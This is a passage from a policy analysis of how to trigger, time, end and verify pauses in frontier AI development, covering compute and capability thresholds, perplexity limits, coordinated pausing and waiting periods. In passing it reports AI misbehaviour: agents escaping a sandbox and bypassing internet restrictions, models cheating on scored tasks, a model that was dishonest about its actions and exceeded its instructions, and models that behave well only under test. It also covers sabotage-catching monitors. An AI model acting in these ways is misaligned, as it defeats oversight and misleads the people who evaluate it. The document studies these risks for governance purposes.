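| Release condition | The evidence or elapsed time that ends the hold | The developer decides that it has done enough |
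| Exemptions | Which work may continue | Capability research continues under the name of safety research |
| Appeal | Who hears it, and whether the hold continues meanwhile | A mistake costs months, or a lawsuit ends every hold |
| Revision date | When the numbers expire | Every new model passes an old trigger |

Amodei would exempt safety work from his proposed waiting period, but somebody has to decide what counts, and that is hard to define. Suppose researchers use a new model to build a better monitoring system, and the model also finds a faster training method. The project was genuine safety work, but the method can also be used to train the next model. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic, which already decides for itself what counts as safety work, also decides when its delayed training run may begin. A standard could narrow this loophole by requiring developers to list exempt projects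 in advance and by capping the computing power those projects use.

Whoever decides on a hold needs some discretion, which worries both sides. Amodei would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still poor. He still supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

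### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Better methods that need less computing | Split the run, or leave some stages out of the count |
| Measured capability | Models that can do more, however the company built them | Abilities nobody tests for | Test with weak tools, or train the model to do badly |
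| Failed safety evaluation | Known kinds of dangerous ability or behaviour | New kinds, and models that behave well only when tested | Choose easy tests, or repeat them until the model passes |
| Incident | Failures that nobody predicted | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Fail to look, or call the event a bug |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A company knows this figure before training starts, so compute is the only one of the four triggers that can stop a dangerous model from being created.

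Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with a quarter of the computing power. Laws have therefore mostly used compute to decide which developers have duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the company then has to assess the risk but may carry on training. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) similarly proposed that models above a compute threshold undergo outside testing in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a model that did badly.

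Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than hold a model when it reaches a capability threshold without matching safety. A cap would always apply, so there would be no trigger to dispute. It would still need an agreed definition of AI research and someone to meter the computers.

An incident trigger doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger, and it has already worked at one company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox (an isolated computer environment). But the developer usually learns of an incident first and can decide not to report it. A company with good monitoring will also record more incidents than a careless one, so a standard should make the consequences of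 concealing an incident much more severe than those of reporting it.

### Three time horizons for one model

A capability trigger can look exact but still depend on a small scoring decision. In June 2026, METR published a measurement of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored tasks on which the model had cheated.

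Cheating here means getting credit without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. A model might attempt 100 tasks, solve 45 honestly, cheat on 30 and fail 25. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 45 per cent. If the tester leaves out the tasks it cheated on, the rate is 45 out of 70, or 64 per cent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75 per cent. The model therefore crosses a 50 per cent line only under the last two rules.

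If a standard started a hold at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would trigger it under the 71-hour figure but not under the 11.3-hour one. At a threshold of 100 hours, only the highest figure, 270 hours, would trigger a hold. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 equals about 18. Two assessors could therefore apply the same standard to the same model behavior and disagree by a year and a half about when the hold should have begun.

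The lowest figure has the advantage of being the only one below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. But counting every cheat as a failure creates a bad incentive, because a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon and is less likely to trigger a hold. It would be better to close the loophole, rerun the task, and record the cheating separately as a possible safety failure.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

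OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids tasks altogether. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* places, then

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

where *L* is the log-perplexity. Lower is better. OpenAI has tracked it for years on a fixed sample of its own code, and published the scores although they help competitors see where it stands. In the table, the last column is e^(−*L*), the average probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

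| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began answering open questions in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% |

The last two rows come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear with even a small rise, from 47 to 50 per cent, and may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a limit based on perplexity, because evaluations can find only the dangers somebody has thought to look for. A limit on a general measure can stop a developer before it reaches a level where the abilities are unknown.

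Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity, as Mint's *Explained* reports. It does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not improve when a model learns to reason step by step, although reasoning makes the model much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. A developer could also deliberately avoid the trigger by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and putting the rest of its computing power into later stages of training.

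There is also a floor below which no model can go, because some text is unpredictable. Nobody knows where that floor is, so the same limit could be tight or loose. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has closed more than a third of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.6, but only about an eighth if the floor is 0.3.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, an objection Microsoft's AI chief made, according to PYMNTS. A standards body could largely fix this by keeping a private collection of recent text and measuring predictions per character instead of per token, though companies would have to let it test their unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons within one company's family of models would be useful even before then. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural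 metric for setting limits, and one of her colleagues, who doubts it is exactly the right metric but prefers it to the amount of compute used. Perplexity would work best as a second trigger, alongside a test of what the finished model can do.

### Coordinated pausing, the 2023 design

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out an early and unusually detailed design for a hold that spreads from one company to the rest. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and published it in September 2023. The trigger is a failed test for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people or finding security flaws in software. The scheme has five steps:

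1. Developers, or outside organisations, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, including fine-tuning. The developer also stops work on similar models, does not release them, restricts access to any already on sale, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause their own similar models and related publications.
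4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a hold starts only when a test finds a dangerous result, whereas a general moratorium stops everyone on a chosen date. Each new finding can start another hold. The scheme also reduces the disadvantage to a company of reporting a dangerous result, because rivals with the same kind of model have to stop too.

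The design has four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and companies face only public pressure. In the second, companies agree in advance to pause together. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and their contracts let the auditor tell all of them when a model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The auditor version looks the most practical for an industry authority, because the companies would not need to negotiate with one another about each pause. Alaga and Schuett still saw competition law as a major obstacle to it.

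The proposal gives no number for the danger threshold and doesn't define "similar". The threshold should be high because a pause is so intrusive, yet low enough to catch truly dangerous models. "Similar" might refer to a model's design, size, training data or compute, and the definition matters once one model's failure also stops work on similar models. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing a test in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With a broad definition of similarity, a careful developer could expect to stop work roughly every second or third year because of somebody else's model.

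Companies have since tried parts of the scheme. Testing before release and testing by outsiders are now routine at the major developers, though Mowshowitz doubts that the tests constrain the companies. Individual companies have also paused, most clearly OpenAI in September. But there is no public example of rivals stopping because one company's model has failed, which is the step that gives the scheme its name. OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

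Alaga and Schuett cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Since then, it has been difficult to get companies to commit to this in a written rule that they cannot later change.

### What company frameworks do at a threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the terms of the game described earlier, Anthropic had concluded that it would lose too much by slowing down while others raced. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of trigger, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and no outsider could test it.

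OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. On 1 September the company placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing Astra two days later, with the full cyber capabilities restricted to a small group. Reaching the Critical level started a debate about safeguards and access but did not by itself keep the model off the market. A company may reasonably decide that restricted access is enough. But a threshold in a standard, however alarming its name, creates a hold only if the text also lists what has to stop.

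Staff at both companies accept that internal policies have limits. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought broader action was necessary. He wants commitments like those in these two frameworks to become mandatory safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

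Copying a framework into law may not be enough. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's AI law while keeping its own policy. He worries that a company could produce one risk report for the regulator and another "for real". An assessor should therefore check the document staff actually use to decide whether to train or release a model.

### How a hold could end

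The simplest release condition is a fixed list of safeguards, such as encrypted storage for the model's weights, a monitor on every agent and two people's approval for risky actions. An assessor can check a list quickly, and every company faces the same one. But a list written for last year's models may miss new ways a model can do harm, and a company that has met every item has no reason to go further.

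A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that a model cannot sabotage the developer's AI research, then divide that claim into smaller ones that each need their own evidence: monitors read all the model's work, they catch nearly all sabotage, and staff can undo whatever gets through. Pachocki has called for shared norms on red-teaming safety cases before a model's first use.

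This approach can adapt to new models and different technical methods. It also has the developer, who knows the model best, write the argument for releasing it, but reviewers may struggle to spot what is missing. Lifland's group has argued that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for pacing. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI much more capable than people. If he is right, an honest reviewer would reject every safety case for the most advanced systems, and the hold would last for years. Reviewers under pressure will probably accept weaker cases.

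Pachocki's own proposal is to keep developers below a common limit until they reach a concrete research goal, such as a successor to the monitors companies now use to check models' reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to The Next Web, OpenAI kept one early model's reasoning hidden partly to reduce the pressure to train it to look good, since reasoning trained to please a reader is poor evidence of what the model is doing. Pachocki expects methods for checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. All companies could benefit from one company's solution, but a hold that waits for a scientific discovery has no predictable end.

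On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in a text published by OpenAI. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes *relative to people*, along with proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold. They said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model does. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

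The most unusual part is their reason, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A good safety case would therefore not always be enough. A developer could show that its model was aligned and still have to wait because people could not follow what it was doing.

Perplexity is an awkward measure for such a limit because it ranks models against each other and has no obvious human score. Time horizons use human working time, but they compare a model with one skilled person, not with a company or government that has AI tools. Constantin notes that the text does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI leaves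 it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and a standards committee could measure that gap but would have no special authority to choose it.

### A sample clause

The numbers below are illustrative. A real body would need to test them on existing models before it adopted them.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every stage of training; any model that its developer expects to match or beat its best released model; and any model derived from these. |
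| Activity held | Further training of the model, its use in AI research, and its release. Older models may stay on sale. |
| Trigger | The model (a) completes at least 30 of 60 private tasks that each take a skilled person about 40 hours; (b) takes a harmful action outside its instructions in more than two of 1,000 simulated jobs; or (c) enters a real outside computer system without permission. |
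| Test method | An outside assessor runs (a) and (b) before the model's first use in AI research and after each later round of training. If the model cheats on a task, the assessor closes the loophole and repeats the task once. A second cheat counts as a success. If the result is between 24 and 36, either side may request 60 more tasks, and 60 successes out of 120 then become the trigger. |
| Decision-maker | Three salaried staff of the standards body, by majority, within three working days of the result. A hold begins if they miss the deadline. After (c), it begins as soon as the developer learns of the event. |
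| Release condition | The developer's monitors catch at least 190 of 200 attempts at sabotage that an outside red team has planted, and independent reviewers accept a safety case. After (b) or (c), the case must also explain the cause. |
| Exemptions | Work to study, contain or monitor the model, using at most 5 per cent of the developer's research computing. The developer lists each project in advance and may not use the results to train a more capable model during the hold. |
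| Appeal | To three outside experts, within ten days. They rule within 15 days, and the hold continues meanwhile. |
| Revision date | The body resets every number after six months. The old ones apply until it does. |

The 40-hour tasks let an assessor test the trigger directly instead of extrapolating from shorter tasks. If three people try each of 60 tasks to establish how long it takes, the 7,200 hours of work would cost about 1.1 million dollars at 150 dollars an hour, which is not expensive by the standards of frontier AI. The monitoring test is strict enough to be informative, because a monitor that really catches only 90 per cent of sabotage would pass about one time in 100.

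A hypothetical model called Alder is trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It completes 47 of the 60 tasks without cheating, and the hold begins. The developer stops using Alder for research but goes on selling its older models. After three weeks it asks for the monitoring test, and its monitors catch 171 of the 200 attempts. The engineers discover that the monitors check each job separately and miss sabotage spread across several. They fix this, and three weeks later the monitors catch 193 of 200 new attempts. The reviewers accept the safety case, and the hold ends. The hold led the developer to improve its monitors, and nobody had to argue about whether Alder was dangerous in general.

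Birch, also invented, is a harder case. Its developer used only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a rule based on compute alone would not have covered it. The clause covers Birch because the developer expects it to beat the best model the developer has released. Birch solves 27 tasks, cheats on six and fails 27. Its score is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, exactly 50 per cent if the assessor leaves out the six tasks, and 55 per cent if cheating counts as success.

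The assessor closes the six loopholes and runs those tasks again. Birch solves two, fails three and finds another way to cheat on one. This brings its total to 30, and the hold begins. The developer asks for the second set of tasks, and Birch completes 26 of them. Its total is now 56 out of 120, four short of the trigger, and the hold ends.

This may be the wrong result. With 120 tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so Birch's true success rate could easily be above 50 per cent. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model with a true rate of 45 per cent would reach 30 out of 60 by luck about one time in four. Using more tasks would reduce both errors but cost more and take longer, and some models would still score near the threshold.

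The body could make the threshold less abrupt by adding a lighter rule for models that score between 24 and 36. Under that rule, Birch's developer might be allowed to use the model for AI research, provided a person reviewed each result before anyone built on it. This would slow the work a little without stopping it, and there would be less reason to dispute the last four tasks.

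## How long to hold a model back

Under a clause like the one that held Alder back, a hold ends only when the developer has shown that its safeguards work. A simpler rule fixes the number of days in advance. Dario Amodei asked for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November 2026. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

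*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei on the range of ways AI models can help build new ones. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model could build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor could do the same. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and may soon be possible. A law that banned only the second case would have to define how much human involvement is enough. A waiting period avoids that problem because it slows every cycle in which a new model helps build the next, however many people take part.

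Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They can use it for safety and security work immediately. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei calls this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could also drop the rule.

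### What the clock covers

The proposed wait applies only to research on more capable models. Staff could let a new model manage the company's servers from the first day, unless another of Amodei's proposed rules prohibited it. An untested model can do harm in that job too.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published about three weeks before the essay, proposes a stricter design. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the wait ended, the developer could use that version of the model only for safety testing. The minimum wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and a newly trained one could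 counter it.

Under this design, the developer may keep training the model during the wait. annawang fears that banning further training would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. A ban could also create an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that all take effect once training resumes.

Either rule needs a definition of a significantly better model. Suppose the law requires a wait for any model that scores 10 per cent higher than the one before. A developer could then produce three new models, each 6 per cent better than the last, and never wait, although the third would be 19 per cent better than the original. annawang closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second new model would then have to wait, because it would be 12 per cent better than the original.

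The drafters also have to decide which existing models a new model must surpass to count as frontier. If only a model that beats every rival's has to wait, the company in second place can catch up while the leader waits. It would be fairer to compare each model with its own developer's earlier ones, and to exempt models below a minimum capability so that small companies are not affected.

### How much delay a hold causes

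A 60-day hold does not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers can go on working with the old one. A simple model shows how much time they lose. Suppose the next generation needs *W* days of research at the speed the old model allows, and the new model would make research *s* times as fast. Without a hold, the work takes *W*/*s* days. With a hold of *h* days, researchers first work for *h* days at the old speed. They then finish the remaining *W* − *h* days of work at the new speed, which takes (*W* − *h*)/*s*. The difference between the two totals is

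delay = *h* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the work would take 100 days with the old model and the new one doubles the speed, the developer needs 50 days without a hold. With a 60-day hold, the developer works for 60 days with the old model and finishes the rest in 20 days with the new one, so the hold delays completion by 30 days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day hold | 60-day hold | 90-day hold |
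|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

Holding models back is useful as a speed limit because a hold of the same length delays AI development more as AI does more of the research. The delay is small while new models add little to research, and it approaches the full length of the hold as they take over the work.

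*s* is probably now near the value in the top row. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI was much of the reason, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If AI caused all of that year's doubling and four new models contributed equally, each made research about 1.19 times as fast (the fourth root of 2). Anthropic's 14-day wait would then delay its next model by about two days.

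The formula is illustrative. It assumes that both speeds stay constant and that research is the bottleneck for the next model. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a summary of arguments about how fast AI might improve once it can do all AI research, lists other possible bottlenecks, including costly experiments and the need to retrain models from scratch. Suppose a new model does half of the work five times as fast, but the other half is spent waiting for experiments that take as long as before. Research overall is then only about 1.7 times as fast, and a 90-day hold delays it by 36 days instead of 72. A hold that falls while everyone is waiting for a training run to finish may cause no delay.

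The formula also fails if the old model can finish the work before the hold ends. If the next generation needs only 50 days of research with the old model, any hold longer than 50 days delays it by 50 × (1 − 1/*s*), or 25 days if the new model would double the speed. But then research on the following generation also starts with an outdated model, and the lost speed accumulates.

annawang notes that the AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that relies on this effect, under which only models trained at least nine months ago could assist AI research. If a company trains a new model every two months, its researchers would be using one that is four or five generations old. If each generation made their work 1.2 times as fast as the last did, they would work at less than half the speed they otherwise would.

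### The holds of 2026

So far, companies have decided for themselves how long to hold a model back, and the details below come from their own accounts. "Reinforcement learning" is a later phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

| Company and hold | Length | Stated reason | What continued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity | Smaller training runs and tests |
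| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security | Presumably, training in lower-risk environments |
| OpenAI, September: training and testing of its most capable models | Open-ended when announced | An agent got past restrictions on internet access | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions | Plans for further training from the same base model |
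| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Work on training data and methods |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Preventing misuse | Sales of existing models |

OpenAI used the August pause to secure its research environments, attack its own safeguards and extend its monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The September pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent on a search task reached public chatbots and exposed users' images, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that pause hurt the company's competitive position.

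In a separate case, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Customers did not get this version, but the cancellation may have done little to slow development because OpenAI hoped to build later versions on the same base.

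Anthropic's six-week delay may similarly set capability back by less than six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that during the delay the company has been improving the data and reinforcement learning environments it will use to train the model, and checking new training methods for safety before adopting them. This work is worthwhile, but a later training run can also benefit from everything else researchers learn while they wait. The model Anthropic starts training in January may therefore be better than the one it would have started in November.

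Developers also gave only some users access to models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, too. But it kept releasing updates to its best models until recently, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei's proposal has no clear precedent in this record. Leaving aside OpenAI's September pause, whose full length is uncertain, no hold in the table is known to have kept a finished model out of AI research for 60 days. OpenAI also imposed most of its holds in response to something that had gone wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay began without an incident, so it is closer to what a standard would require.

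### The case against a fixed wait

Many critics think the wait is far too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. This overstates the delay, because he assumes that no research happens during each wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is 42 days.

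In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar figure using the AI Futures Project's more detailed forecasting model. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. For six waits to add up to one year, each would have to delay the next model by about 61 days. A 90-day wait does that only if each new model makes research at least three times as fast.

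So the critics are right about the arithmetic, at least for the lengths now proposed. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI also thinks the proposal would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

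Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He presents the 14 days as a small first step. Starting small has some merit, since an agency that already runs a 60-day wait can lengthen it much faster than a legislature can create one. The wait also causes more delay as AI takes over more of the research, which is when the danger grows.

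Anthropic's choice of 14 days for itself is harder to defend. Häggström objects that the company will not adopt a 60-day wait unless its competitors do. If a new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, going from 14 days to 60 would delay the next model by about eight more days. Anthropic has already accepted a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining. If the speedup is much larger, the 60-day wait would delay the next model further, but Anthropic would also have a better reason to adopt it.

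A longer wait for everyone depends on Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support a strong bill. He says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill so far, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

Another complaint is that any fixed number of days is arbitrary. The passage proposing 60 to 90 days gives no calculation, and a wait ends on schedule even if nobody has found out what the model can do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case could give companies a stamp of approval for carrying on dangerously. Companies could use a completed wait the same way. The standard should therefore treat the wait as a minimum and also require companies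 to meet the release condition.

A fixed waiting period before release is easy to check, because an assessor needs only the start and end dates. A developer also cannot shorten it by choosing an easy test. Its length need not be arbitrary, since drafters can base it on how long the tests take.

Some tests go faster with more computers. To be 95 per cent confident that a model causes harm in fewer than one job in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent jobs with no harm. If each job takes a day, 300 copies of the model can finish them in ten days. But ten days of testing can't show how a model behaves over a 30-day project, however many copies are run. annawang expects some problems to be hard to find in short tests, including those that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of agents.

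A sensible minimum wait would therefore be long enough to test the model on the longest job the developer will let it do unsupervised, make repairs, and repeat the test. For 30-day jobs and ten days of repairs, that is 70 days, which is within Amodei's range. With the same time for repairs, a 14-day wait would limit unsupervised jobs to two days. A standard could let developers choose the shorter wait if they also accepted the shorter limit on unsupervised work.

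The objection about rivals is that they gain while a company waits. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and hostile account. A law that applied to every US developer would remove most of this problem within the country.

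A US waiting period would not bind China. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If each new model doubles the speed of research, four 90-day holds would set US developers back 180 days, which would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well. If each model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the four holds would set them back 60 days. The more the wait slows US development, the more of the lead it uses up, so an agency that lengthens the wait would have to keep track of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei says and that the US has other ways to slow China. Both support tighter export controls.

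Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, even though it was waiting alone. They were up about 8 per cent in early trading, according to The Straits Times, and closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

In August, David Sacks compared federal testing of models before release to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win as a result. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints his remarks. A fixed wait does not create a queue, because developers can wait at the same time, but the agency's power to extend the wait could create one if the agency has too few testers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says little about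 how to control the officials who would hold this power. To address both objections, the law could end any extension after 30 days unless the agency publishes a reason to renew it.

### What to do with the time

Some safety work has to happen before training. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so a delay that starts after training comes too late to build secure computers for the model. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to secure its computers. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were. But Amodei believes it is typical of what AI is finding across the industry. If he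 is right, companies that have not looked probably have thousands of issues too.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. This slows capability research even if the new model is little help with it. A standard could require a similar transfer during every hold, so that capability teams don't spend the hold preparing experiments to launch when it ends.

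After training, the long tests should start first because nobody can speed them up. While they run, an outside red team can attack the monitors, and engineers can repair whatever the team breaks. The long tests then run again on the repaired system, and outside reviewers can read the results before the wait ends.

The exemption for safety work matters most here because it gives safety researchers the new model first. Suppose the model doubles the speed of both safety and capability research. During a 60-day hold, safety researchers do work that would have taken 120 days with the old model, while capability researchers, who still have the old model, do 60 days' work. If the new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, safety researchers do 72 days' work during the same hold, and a 14-day hold gains them less than three days. These gains also depend on how many people do safety work and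 how much computing power they have, and a standard could set a minimum for both.

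## Checking that a company has slowed down

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's 14-day wait or either start date of its delayed training run. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. None of this suggests that Anthropic is lying, but an announcement alone gives its rivals little reason to slow down too.

### What to write down before a pause

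Much of the evidence has to exist before the pause begins. A delay is the gap between two dates, and a company can lengthen it on paper by claiming afterwards that it had meant to start earlier. To check a delayed training run, an assessor would need these records in advance:

| Record | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The planned start date, with the bookings of computers and staff behind it | Inventing an early date afterwards |
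| A definition of "start", such as the first run to use more than 1 per cent of the planned computing | Calling the first weeks of training a trial |
| The work that will stop and the work that will continue | Moving the delayed work to another team |
| The planned use of the computers in the meantime | Training a similar model under another name |
| The condition for starting, and who decides | Starting whenever it suits the company |
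| Every later change, with its date and reason | Rewriting the plan to match what happened |

The company's chip bookings are better evidence than the plan, because the company makes them for its own purposes and pays for them. A developer that has reserved 50,000 chips from 15 November probably meant to use them.

A company can prove when it wrote a plan without revealing the contents. It publishes a hash of the document, the same sort of fingerprint that annawang would have developers send to an auditor, and releases the document after the pause. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. However, a company could publish hashes of five plans with different start dates and later release only the most flattering one. It is safer to give every plan to an auditor, who can count them.

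Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, records the delay but does not give the original start date, so investors could not compare it with the eventual one.

### What outsiders can see

Some signs of pace are visible without the company's help.

| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power | Whether the computers are busy | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
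| Chip purchases | How much computing a company may have later | What it does with the chips it has |
| Release dates | When customers got a model | When training ended and staff began to use it |
| Scores of released models | How fast public models improve | Anything the company has not released |
| Published figures on staff output | Whether staff produce more | How much of the output speeds up research |

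Power use would probably reveal little even if a developer really had paused. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips that could each earn $2 an hour. Leaving them idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million, so it will use them for customers or experiments, and the data centre will draw nearly as much electricity as before. Chip purchases reveal even less about a short pause, because a company orders chips long before it needs them.

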